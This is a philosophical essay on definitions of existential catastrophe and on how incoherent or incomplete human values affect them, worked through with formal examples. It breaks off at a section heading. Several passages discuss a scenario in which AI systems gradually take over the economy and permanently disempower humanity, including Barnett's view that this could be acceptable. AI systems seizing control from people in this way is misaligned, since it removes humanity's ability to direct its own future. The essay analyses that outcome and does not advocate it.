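# Value-Laden Definitions of Existential Catastrophe and the Incoherence of Human Values

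## What the definitions say and what it means to call values incoherent

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes premature human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, meaning what humanity could still achieve. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in the early 2000s, and people who study nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence now use it to distinguish the worst outcomes from disasters that humanity could recover from. Besides extinction, the definition covers futures in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers and in comfort, but most of what they or their descendants could have achieved has become permanently impossible. Calling such a future a catastrophe seems to require some standard of what is worth achieving, and critics doubt that human values can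 supply one.

The standard matters in a future where AI systems gradually take over nearly all economic work and most economic decisions. Wages disappear, but people live well on investments and public payments, and the economy grows fast. Almost all of its output goes into projects that the AI systems run for their own purposes, and people never regain the power to redirect it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly this future and calls it "an enormous loss of human potential", even if nobody lives worse than people do today, because humanity could no longer steer resources toward ends it chose.

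Matthew Barnett does not think a loss of human power would necessarily be a disaster. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett distinguished a world where humans receive under 1% of income but live very well from one where AIs keep humans poor and oppressed, and considered the first OK. Replying to Kulveit's 2025 forum post about gradual disempowerment, Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, arguing that aristocrats lost relative power but did not necessarily end up worse off, while most other people gained, and that few people now regret the change. On this view, AI systems might also be beings whose interests count.

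Part of this dispute is factual. For instance, one might doubt that property law would restrain systems far more capable than the people it protects. But the two sides would still disagree even if they accepted that both the prosperity and the loss of control would last. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include permanent disempowerment among their existential outcomes and acknowledge that this involves "normative judgments about which forms of influence matter". Some arguments about AI depend directly on that judgement. The final premise of Carlsmith's (2022) argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe.

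### Bostrom's definition and its two halves

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most people now cite the restatement in Bostrom (2013), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where the two possibilities are premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The restatement added "premature" to exclude the case in which humanity achieves much of its potential and then reaches the physical limits of the universe, which Bostrom counts as a success. It also added "desirable", which puts a value judgement into the definition.

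The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is deliberately broad. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species matches what people have reason to value, so descendants who had evolved or engineered themselves into something else would still count, and machines might too. This complicates the prosperous, disempowered future, because whether the potential of intelligent life has been lost there depends partly on whether the AI systems have inherited it.

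Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes. All of them refer to technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

| Class | What happens | Kind of criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Descriptive |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity: civilization collapses for good, progress levels off, or collapse and recovery keep repeating | Descriptive |
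| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | Normative |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them | Normative |

The right-hand column follows what Bostrom says about the classes. Human extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination have normative ones, and Bostrom concludes that existential risk is in part an evaluative concept. (A descriptive definition is one that people can apply without judging anything good or bad. An evaluative definition is one that they can apply only by making such a judgement.)

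In the definition of flawed realization, "irremediably" calls for a prediction, while "dismally" also calls for a value judgment. "Irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly put the situation right later, which is a hard prediction to make about what people and machines will be able to do. "Dismally" means that the future contains only a small part of the value it could have contained, and deciding whether that is true requires a way of scoring futures. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich and capable machine civilization without consciousness, where there would arguably be nobody to enjoy the wealth. Someone who thinks that knowledge or complexity has value even when no one experiences it could score that world quite differently.

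The problem was already visible in 2002. Bostrom's earlier scheme included the "shriek", a forerunner of flawed realization in which humanity reaches some enhanced, posthuman form, but one that covers a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. His example was a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman civilization eighty years from now. Almost everyone alive today would be dead by then, barring great advances in life extension or the widespread freezing of bodies for later revival. If "desirable" gives special weight to people alive now, even this smooth transition becomes a major existential risk. Bostrom called this a profound problem in axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others, and left it unresolved.

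Bostrom thinks the evaluative half of the concept is still workable. His 2013 paper compares existential risk with democracy. Anyone can tell that a black hole is not a democracy without doing political philosophy, but other cases require a view about what democracy ought to be. Likewise, he expects general agreement about a future in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused. That seems right, and it limits the problem, but there is no such agreement about the prosperous, disempowered future.

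### Ord's shorter version

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risks as risks that threaten this. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the definition as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. Ord doesn't need to mention extinction separately, because it destroys potential too, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something close to Bostrom's wider phrase. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord as deliberately leaving open both how much potential must be lost, so long as very little remains, and exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Several ways of measuring that potential exist, and they do not always agree.

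Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe differ in what becomes permanent. Extinction leaves no people, and an unrecoverable collapse leaves people without civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives but is, in Ord's words, "locked into a terrible form" that is worth little or nothing.

The two schemes treat stagnation differently. If progress levels off permanently somewhat above the present level, Bostrom classifies the outcome as permanent stagnation, using the descriptive test of whether humanity reached technological maturity. In Ord's scheme, the outcome is neither extinction nor the collapse of civilization, so it can only count as a catastrophe if it is a dystopia, which requires judging that it contains little of value compared with what was possible. Ord accepts that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilization, simply freezing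 that state would be a catastrophe, much as parents who choose not to educate a child may do lasting harm without causing any immediate suffering. Value judgements therefore decide more cases in Ord's scheme than in Bostrom's.

Dystopias also raise the question of whose values we should use to judge a future. According to the EA Forum's summary, Ord divides dystopias by whether none, some, or most or all of the people living in them want them, and the last kind are "desired dystopias". Ord's examples, as listed by Convergence Analysis, include a world that forever fails to recognise some important injustice, and one whose people deliberately replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling because they do not realise how much less valuable the machines are. If such worlds are catastrophes, the standard can't just be what their inhabitants prefer. It can't just be what everybody prefers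 today either. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie offering humanity any future it likes, and points out that even a unanimous humanity could choose one that looked best at the time but was dismally flawed.

Bostrom's account of the standard changed between the two papers. In 2002 he described the worst survivable harms as ones that radically reduce people's potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to", which makes their aspirations the measure. In 2013 he distinguished between valuing outcomes by a particular agent's preferences and assigning them the value that is ethically warranted, and chose the second. He did not try to settle which moral theory determines that value, but for simplicity worked with one on which the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when they occur. Inconsistency in what people want is a direct problem for a standard based on their aspirations, but it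 is a problem for an ethically warranted standard only if what is warranted depends on what people want.

### Four things "incoherent" can mean

People who call human values incoherent may mean any of four problems, and these do not all damage the definition in the same way.

Suppose a person choosing a flat always takes the lower rent unless it means a commute more than ten minutes longer. Flat A costs £800 a month and is 40 minutes from work, flat B costs £900 and is 30 minutes away, and flat C costs £1,000 and is 20 minutes away. The person prefers A to B, and B to C, because each time the cheaper flat adds only ten minutes to the commute. But they prefer C to A, because an extra twenty minutes each way is too much. Each choice looks sensible on its own, yet for every flat there is another that the person prefers. Values like these are cyclic. No scores can represent them, since the scores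 would have to satisfy v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A). If someone's ranking of futures were cyclic in this way, there would be no best future to measure the others against.

Another person has two job offers, one near her ageing parents and one abroad. She doesn't think either is better, but she doesn't think they are equally good, because then an extra £500 a year would make the job abroad better, and she doesn't think it would. Her values are incomplete because they leave this pair unranked. Unlike the flat-hunter's preferences, hers don't form a cycle, and she may easily rank both jobs above unemployment.

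Sometimes each person's values are in perfect order and the problem appears only when somebody tries to combine them. Three siblings inherit a house.

- The eldest would rather sell it than rent it out, and rent it out than live in it.
- The middle one would rather rent it out than live in it, and live in it than sell it.
- The youngest would rather live in it than sell it, and sell it than rent it out.

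Put to a vote, selling beats renting by two to one, renting beats living there by two to one, and living there beats selling by two to one. The siblings could break the circle by giving the eldest the final say or by fixing the order of the votes, but the outcome would then reflect that choice as much as what they value. The complaint about human values is that people disagree and that no fair rule turns their rankings into a single one. Disagreement alone is a smaller problem, since friends who like different restaurants can take turns.

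The last problem is that a person's values after reflection can depend on the order in which she meets the arguments. Imagine someone with no settled view about eating meat. If she first reads accounts of slaughterhouses, she becomes a vegetarian, and later arguments for traditional farming seem to her like excuses. If she reads the farming arguments first, she ends up defending humane husbandry and sees the slaughterhouse accounts as a case for reform. In both cases she reasons carefully and stands by the result, and her values are never circular or incomplete. But "what she would value after reflection" has more than one answer, so anyone who wants to use her considered values as a standard has to say which reflection they mean.

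These all differ from being unsure what is valuable. Bostrom illustrates that uncertainty with an event that reduces biodiversity and has no other significant effects. Someone may not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. If she is unsure whether the loss would be bad but sure that it would not be good, she has reason to prevent it. Bostrom extends this to existential risk, where a future can count as a risk when people reasonably judge that it *might* be existentially bad, even if there would in fact be nothing bad about it.

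That reasoning works only if there is an answer for her to be unsure about. The flat-hunter has no such answer, because even if she knew every fact about the flats and her own preferences, she would still prefer another flat to whichever one she picked. So Bostrom's treatment of uncertainty does not automatically apply to incoherence. It would apply for someone who believes that there are truths about value independent of anyone's rankings, because that person can treat cyclic or conflicting rankings as mistakes about those truths and be uncertain which rankings are mistaken.

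### The objection

Torres (2015) raises an early version of the worry in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*. A transhumanist, who wants humanity to use technology to outgrow its present biology, might say that life fulfils its potential through ever more productivity, growth and information processing. An anarcho-primitivist might say that it does so by returning to the hunter-gatherer life that people began to give up 12,000 years ago. Torres holds that no "facts of the matter" could settle what "potential" means. The example shows that people disagree about this almost as deeply as they can, but the claim that nothing could settle the disagreement needs a separate defence.

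Made explicit, the incoherence objection runs as follows. Later sections test each of its steps.

1. The non-extinction claim, that AI may bring about a future which people survive but which counts as an existential catastrophe, needs a value standard.
2. Human values supply no coherent value standard.
3. So the non-extinction claim has no definite content.

If the objection succeeds, there is no determinate question about the prosperous, disempowered future for Kulveit and colleagues or Barnett to be right or wrong about. The objection appears not to apply to the claim that AI may cause humanity's premature extinction, since Bostrom's criterion for extinction is descriptive, but whether it applies is disputed.

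Defining existential catastrophe without value terms might avoid step 1, but Greaves observes that the only existing definitions without such terms cover extinction alone. Greaves also doubts that such a definition would help much when people disagree about values, because they could then agree on which events count as existential catastrophes but would still argue about how bad those events are.

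Step 2 assumes that the standard has to come from human values. Someone who takes Bostrom's "ethically warranted" literally may deny this. The step also means something different for each kind of incoherence. Cyclic values can leave no best future to compare with. Incomplete values still rank many pairs of futures, and could easily place the miserable life in the wrecked ecosystem below most of the alternatives. When people disagree and no fair rule combines their rankings, there are many standards, which may still give the same verdict on some futures. The same is true for a person whose reflection could lead to several different conclusions. Step 3 therefore follows from step 2 only if the incoherence affects the particular comparison that the non-extinction claim makes.

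## How a loss of potential is measured

Which futures the non-extinction claim compares, and how, depends on what "potential" measures. Bostrom does not spell this out, as Convergence Analysis points out. Ord discusses it only in an endnote to *The Precipice*, which Carlsmith quotes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

The endnote suggests two approaches. The simple one equates the value of humanity's potential with "the value of the best future open to us", so an existential catastrophe happens when the best remaining future is worth only a small fraction of the best one people could previously have reached. The other allows for how hard each future is to reach. Ord's example is the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. An expected value is the average value of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves examines both approaches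 along with plain expected value, and argues that only plain expected value gives the right results.

### The best future still open

If potential is the value of the best future still open, it can fall but never rise, because possible futures seem to become impossible over time but impossible ones can't become possible. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party and so never meets the soulmate who was there. An existential catastrophe would be the same kind of loss for humanity.

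But Greaves doubts that any future ever becomes completely impossible. Even after everyone has died, there is a minuscule chance that a random quantum fluctuation will recreate humanity atom for atom. If so, the best possible future always stays the same, so even extinction doesn't reduce humanity's potential.

The natural reply is to count only realistic futures, as Carlsmith's working definition does by referring to the paths along which civilization "could realistically develop". But as Greaves notes, "realistic" must then mean something like "probable enough", and a probability cut-off gives strange results. Suppose we ignore any future with a probability below 2%. Then a disaster that leaves a 1% chance of a full recovery has destroyed nearly all of humanity's potential, while one that leaves a 3% chance has destroyed none.

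The best-future reading also goes wrong in a case that is more ordinary than quantum fluctuations. In this case, which Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. There is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. Suppose that humanity was previously certain of a free future worth 100, and that a future under the regime is worth 2. The best future still open is worth 100, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. The expected value, however, has dropped from 100 to about 3 (1% of 100 plus 99% of 2). Nobody who worries about existential catastrophe would want a definition to exclude this takeover because of the 1% chance of escape.

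The best-future reading also ignores every future except the best one. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari points out that the futures open to humanity include ones with genocide and long ages of mass suffering. If potential were the whole set of open futures, extinction would be bad partly because it prevented those, which is absurd. Maheshwari suggests restricting potential to the good futures, or to a "positive potential" that humanity ought to fulfil. Counting only the best future avoids the absurdity, but it also means that humanity's potential would not change if people made permanent global slavery impossible while leaving the best future exactly as likely as before, even though that would be an enormous achievement.

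### What humanity could achieve if it acted well

Ord's other suggestion is to measure potential by how well things would go, on average, if humanity followed the best possible policy. On this reading, potential still depends on luck but not on how foolishly or wickedly humanity might act. This has some appeal, since people often use a talented but lazy student's "potential" to mean what the student would achieve by working.

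Greaves objects that many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy in them. A permanent dictatorship is bad because the dictators will go on ruling. Measuring potential by the best that humanity could do means assuming that the dictators step down, so the dictatorship no longer counts as a catastrophe. Carlsmith makes a similar point about treating a future as "open" regardless of how likely it is. Splendid futures are open to a totalitarian regime, or to AI systems that have taken control, in the sense that they could choose them, but Carlsmith could also choose to jump out of a window, however unlikely that is.

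The objection is strongest when the people who would have to act well are the ones causing the harm, and weaker when control has passed to something outside humanity. In the prosperous but disempowered future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could no longer redirect most of the economy even if everyone acted as wisely as possible. The expected value of humanity's best policy has therefore fallen, so on the best-policy reading potential has been lost. But if the AI systems count as part of "humanity", as some machines might on Bostrom's broad definition, the best policy would include those systems behaving well, and there would be no loss on this reading.

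### Expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed dropping potential and defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They argued for this with their own version of the escape-hatch case, in which a totalitarian regime takes over and leaves only a slight chance of escape. They argued that Bostrom's definition makes it awkward either to call the takeover an existential catastrophe or to deny that it is one. Denying it seems wrong, since people have the same reasons to avoid the takeover as to avoid any other existential catastrophe. But if humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent, and it looks odd to have called the takeover an existential catastrophe.

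Expected value can fall a long way without reaching zero, and it can recover. If the regime takes over and somebody later closes off the last route of escape, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count two existential catastrophes, because each event destroys most of the remaining expected value. If people escape instead, the takeover still counts as a catastrophe, and they call the escape an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value. They suggest that the origin of life on Earth was one.

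Greaves concludes from the escape hatch that an event can be catastrophic just by moving a lot of probability from much better futures to much worse ones, even if it makes nothing impossible. Expected value is the standard way to account for such shifts. She suggests, "without watertight argument", that once "potential" has its most sensible meaning, definitions based on potential are equivalent to definitions based on expected value, and that it is less confusing to talk about expected value directly. People who prefer another rule for evaluating risky prospects can use that instead. Her argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as her case against the two readings that Ord proposed.

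The change matters in practice because the two approaches measure a loss against different baselines. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of a magnificent future worth 100 and a 90% chance of a decent one worth 5, with extinction worth 0. An event then makes the decent future certain. The best future open to humanity falls from 100 to 5, a loss of 95%, while the expected value falls from 14.5 to 5, a loss of about 66%. If the magnificent future had had only a 1% chance, the expected value would have fallen from 5.95 to 5, a loss of about 16%. On the expected-value reading, settling permanently for a decent future may therefore not be an existential catastrophe if there was little reason to expect anything better.

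The choice of measure matters for flawed realization, which Bostrom defined by how little of the possible value a future contains. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that his definition compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. We can also learn little about what life in a future is like from its low score against the best possible one. A contribution to the *Better Futures* discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse on the EA Forum points out that a world worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible future need not be barren, and might be wildly better than today's. People who use expected value avoid treating every such world as a catastrophe, but, as Carlsmith notes, they have to estimate how good the future looks now, which is hard.

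### Greaves's test

To turn "a large fraction of expected value" into a test, one has to say what it is a fraction of. Greaves uses extinction as the benchmark. The value of humanity's future is the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly, and an event is an existential catastrophe if it loses a large fraction of that amount. In symbols, an event C passes the test when

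E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

Here E(now) is the expected value of the future given present evidence, E(C) is the expected value if C happens, and E(X) is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The left-hand side is the expected value lost if C happens. The bracket on the right is the expected loss from extinction, and α is the fraction of that loss that counts as large. Greaves says that α could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable, and she thinks some arbitrariness is appropriate because the concept is vague. Ord's wording requires both that "the greater part of our potential is gone", which suggests something over half, and that "very little remains", which suggests something nearer 90%.

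Wherever the threshold α is set, many bad events fall below it. *Maxipok* is Bostrom's principle that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against it with a case in which governments could form a strong world government. This would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but make future civilization permanently 5% less valuable. If survival without the world government is worth 100 and extinction 0, declining to form it has an expected value of 99 and forming it has an expected value of 95. Forming it is therefore the worse choice, even though it reduces existential risk and the 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

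Greaves also considers a version that uses the value an event actually destroys instead of expected value. She regards this as a reasonable alternative, but it has the strange result that helping someone across the road could be an existential catastrophe. Trivial actions change who meets whom and therefore who is later born, and one of those people might found a permanent tyranny a century later. Under the expected-value version, the action isn't a catastrophe, because nobody could have foreseen the connection and the action was just as likely to prevent a tyranny as to cause one.

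Greaves's preferred definition requires the loss to be permanent, which rules out large but temporary losses. Suppose a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than anyone expects to live after 2200, and all of them suffer unrelieved torture. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as that from extinction, but the cases that people worry about are not like this.

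### Bad news and bad events

The test compares present expectations with expectations "supposing that C happens", and there is more than one way to suppose something. Tracking how someone's expectations change over time would not work, because extinction would leave nobody whose expectations could fall.

Greaves shows what is at stake with a case called Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. Powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. The question is whether it would be an existential catastrophe for everyone else to find out that the regime is permanent.

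If "supposing" means conditioning, the ordinary way of updating probabilities on new evidence, then the discovery that a dictatorship is permanent counts as an existential catastrophe. Say that people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and that a free future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship 5 and extinction 0. The expected value is 90.5. Conditioning on the discovery makes it practically certain that the regime is permanent, so the expected value falls to about 5. The loss of 85.5 is more than 90% of the original value, which is enough to meet the definition. But the discovery didn't cause that damage, because the dictatorship was already permanent before people learned about it.

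Counterfactual imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis described, gives the other answer. It measures what the discovery would change, rather than what it would be evidence for. A falling barometer, for example, is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down wouldn't cause one. Imaging takes the probability of each possible world in which people don't find such evidence and moves it to worlds in which they do, but where everything the discovery doesn't cause stays the same. The probability of a world in which the regime can still be overthrown therefore moves to one in which it can still be overthrown but people have misleading evidence that it can't. The chance of a permanent dictatorship stays at 10% and the expected value stays at 90.5, so the discovery causes no loss.

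Earlier versions of the definition had the same difficulty with bad news. Carlsmith worried that, on a suitably subjective notion of expected value, learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought could be an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had tried to avoid this by using objective probabilities, without saying exactly what those are. Greaves uses evidential probabilities, the ones that a given body of evidence supports, and avoids the problem through imaging, because learning the size of the universe doesn't shrink it. She also wouldn't be especially worried if such discoveries did count as catastrophes. This would not lead people to waste resources preventing them, since people could only make bad news less likely by making good news less likely too.

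Catastrophes that everyone already knows about pose another, smaller puzzle. If a permanent dictatorship had taken over in 2010, the evidence available in 2023 would already include the takeover, so supposing that it happened would change nothing, and it would seem not to be a catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence people had before it happened. Another solution is to use the chances that appear in large-scale theories of politics and society. These chances can shift when a regime takes over, whether or not anyone notices, but someone would have to specify which theories are relevant.

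### What kind of value standard the test needs

All of that work concerns the word "expected" and leaves "value" as open as it was. When *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* appeared in 2015, a commenter on its announcement complained that the paper's definition "just transfers all the burden onto the word 'value'", which was slippery and open to wildly different interpretations. For Christians, the commenter wrote, an irrefutable discovery that the story of Jesus was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe.

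The example isn't very good, because it is another case of bad news. If the story was a hoax, it was a hoax before anyone found out, and the discovery itself destroys no prospect of salvation. But the complaint holds without the example. Someone else in the discussion mentioned uploading, the transfer of human minds to computers, followed by the end of biological humanity. Some people would regard that as a continuation of human life and others as everybody's death, and a theory of probability can't settle which of them is right.

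Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge in their report that their definition depends largely on its last words, where "value" means whatever people care about and want in the world. In the *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* discussion, the reply on the authors' side was that value is "deliberately subjective". Another participant considered avoiding value by counting humanity's remaining options, an idea credited to Daniel Dewey, but expected this to reduce to counting particles or measuring energy, which is not what anyone cares about.

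The test can work with many different standards of value, but the standard must do more than rank futures from best to worst. Suppose that humanity is certain to have a future in which people direct their own affairs, and that some event would instead make the prosperous, disempowered future certain. The table gives three sets of scores that all rank the futures in the same order.

| | Scoring A | Scoring A with a new zero and unit | Scoring B |
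| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People direct their own future | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| Prosperous but disempowered | 5 | 60 | 80 |
| Immediate painless extinction | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Loss from disempowerment, as a share of the loss from extinction | 95% | 95% | 20% |

Whether α is 50% or 90%, the event is an existential catastrophe under scoring A but not under scoring B. We can't use the ranking to decide which scoring is right, because it doesn't show whether prosperous disempowerment is closer in value to the best of the three futures or to the worst. People who agree on the ranking can therefore disagree about whether there has been an existential catastrophe.

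The middle column doubles every score in scoring A and adds 50, and the verdict stays the same. Any such rescaling preserves the verdict, because the test uses only differences between expected values. Adding a constant to every score leaves those differences unchanged, and multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies both sides of the inequality equally. Similarly, twenty degrees Celsius is halfway between ten and thirty, and it is still halfway when all three are converted to Fahrenheit, as 50, 68 and 86. Because the test uses only differences, it also does not need an absolute zero of value. As Greaves points out, even "ninety per cent of the value" refers to a fraction of a difference.

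Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classifies scales by which changes to their numbers are allowed. The item at the median stays there under any change that preserves order. An item at the mean stays there only under much more restricted changes, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An expected value is a mean, so it needs a scale that allows only these restricted changes. Someone with only a ranking of futures could say that the median future had got worse, but not that most of the expected value was gone.

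### Where the sizes could come from

Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series about how good the future could be, defines the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future in between is worth 0.3, for example, if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

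The same idea makes it easier to see what Greaves's test says. Rearranging the inequality gives

E(C) < (1 − α) × E(now) + α × E(X)

The right-hand side is the expected value of a gamble in which humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct with probability α, and otherwise keeps its present prospects. So an event is an existential catastrophe if it would be worse than that gamble. If α is 90%, anyone who calls the prosperous, disempowered future an existential catastrophe in this sense has to think it would be worse than a 90% chance of everybody dying tomorrow and a 10% chance of carrying on as now. If α is 50%, they have to think it would be worse than a coin toss between those outcomes.

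That is a lot to believe about a future in which people live well, and many people who would regret the loss of control would not accept it. But it is not absurd, because if the future could contain vastly more than the disempowered one does, a small chance of keeping that possibility might be worth more. Forethought points out that its own pessimistic view, on which only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, has similar consequences. People who hold that view should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Even if the gamble is the better prospect, it doesn't follow that anyone may take it on everyone else's behalf.

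A value standard that can rank gambles, and not just the outcomes themselves, can therefore supply the sizes that the test needs. But the ranking has to be orderly. Forethought relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantees a scale of the right kind, fixed except for its zero and unit, if the ranking meets four conditions:

- For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good (completeness).
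- If one prospect is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third (transitivity).
- If one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle (continuity).
- Mixing the same further prospect into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, doesn't change which side is better (independence).

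The flat-hunter with cyclic preferences violates transitivity, and the woman who can't rank her two job offers violates completeness. Forethought describes completeness as a very substantive assumption and says that a view could violate the conditions without being obviously unreasonable. On some views, outcomes can't be better or worse from an impartial standpoint at all, so there are no values to measure. The conditions guarantee a complete scale for every prospect, but the rearranged inequality shows that a single verdict requires only a comparison between the event and the gamble. Someone whose values are incomplete or cyclic elsewhere might still be clear about that comparison.

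### If extinction would be an improvement

The benchmark itself involves a value judgement. Suppose someone thinks the future will contain more suffering than happiness, and scores humanity's present prospects at −20 and extinction at 0. Extinction would then be a loss of −20, or a gain of 20. With α at 90%, the right-hand side of the original inequality would be −18.

An event that changes nothing loses 0, which is greater than −18, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. An event that raises the future's expected value from −20 to −10 also counts, because its loss of −10 is greater than −18. The only events that fail the test are those that improve the future by 18 or more, including extinction.

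The test becomes unreliable even before the sign changes, because it is limited to enormous losses only when extinction would be an enormous loss. If extinction is only mildly bad, an event that is nearly as bad counts as an existential catastrophe. If extinction is exactly neutral, the right-hand side is zero and any loss of expected value counts, however slight.

Greaves acknowledges this assumption, noting that the badness of premature extinction is controversial and that her definitions will pick out very bad events only if such extinction is enormously bad. Applying the test only when E(now) is greater than E(X) would avoid the absurd verdicts, but people who think humanity's extinction would be no loss would then have no test for the other outcomes they fear. Many of them would still regard a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe. Greaves suggests finding a different benchmark for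 them, depending on why they think extinction is not bad. If their reason is the harm that humans do to other animals, for example, the benchmark could be the value of the human lives that extinction would prevent, excluding effects on animals.

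## What happens when there is no single consistent standard of value

Greaves's test is whether an event would be worse than a gamble between immediate extinction and humanity's present prospects. Applying it requires only this comparison, but the comparison is sometimes impossible when values are circular, incomplete or different from person to person.

### Cycles

Suppose three futures are still open to humanity. In F1 people spread to other stars, in F2 they stay on Earth and look after it, and in F3 they gradually turn themselves into machines. Three equally large groups rank the futures, from best to worst, as follows:

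- F1, F2, F3
- F2, F3, F1
- F3, F1, F2

Suppose two thirds of people prefer future F1 to F2, two thirds prefer F2 to F3, and two thirds prefer F3 to F1, the same pattern as the three siblings' votes about their house. If the majority's preference is the standard of value, no future is best, so "the value of the best future open to us" refers to nothing. Expected value is also undefined, because no set of scores for the three futures can match these preferences.

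Suppose an event permanently closes off F3. F1 becomes the best future, since a majority prefers it to F2. Humanity has gone from having no best future to having one, which doesn't sound like a loss. Yet most people would rather have had F3 than F1. Both descriptions are accurate, so we can't tell from the majority's preferences whether anything was lost. The same problem arises if the event closes off F1 or F2 instead. Without F1, the best future is F2, but most people prefer F1 to it, and without F2, the best is F3, but most people prefer F2.

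Asking people to choose by comparing the futures in pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the winner can depend on which pairs they compare first. Suppose they prefer F1 to F2, F2 to F3, and F3 to F1. If they start by comparing F1 with F2 and F2 with F3, the winners are F1 and F2, and F1 wins the final comparison. If they start by comparing F1 with F3 and F2 with F3, the winners are F3 and F2, and F2 wins the final comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses a similar example to explain what the economist Charles Plott called path independence, which cyclic preferences lack.

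An individual's preferences can form such cycles too. Experimenters have often found them when asking people about options two at a time, and in 1954 Kenneth May explained them by analogy with voting. Someone who prefers whichever option is better on more criteria is in effect holding a vote among the criteria. A person who cares about adventure, nature and long life could therefore rank the three futures in a circle.

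But this problem only affects comparisons among the three futures in the circle. If there is also a fourth future, F4, a miserable and permanent tyranny that all three groups rank last, then an event that leaves only F4 is a loss on everyone's ranking. If everyone would also prefer a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of present prospects to F4, the event passes Greaves's test at the 90% threshold without anyone having to decide which of the first three futures is best.

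### Gaps

Incomplete values cause a different problem. Someone might be sure that the prosperous future in which people have permanently lost control would be better than a gamble with a 95% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of present prospects. She might also be sure that it would be worse than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of present prospects, but be unable to rank it against the gambles in between.

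Her values imply only that the loss is between 10% and 95% of the loss from extinction. The test's threshold falls within that range whether it is set at 50% or 90%, so her values don't determine whether the loss counts as large.

Splitting the difference and calling the loss 52.5% would be a mistake. If the loss were exactly 52.5%, the prosperous future would be exactly as good as a gamble with a 52.5% chance of extinction, so making that future a little more prosperous would make it better than the gamble. She doesn't think it would, just as an extra £500 didn't settle the choice between the two job offers.

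A set of scales can represent her values. Each scale puts extinction at 0 and present prospects at 100, but the prosperous future scores 6 on some scales and 89 on others. She ranks one prospect above another only when it is higher on every scale. She resembles a committee that acts only when its members are unanimous, so a rule for handling disagreement between people could also handle the gaps in her ranking.

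### What Arrow's theorem shows

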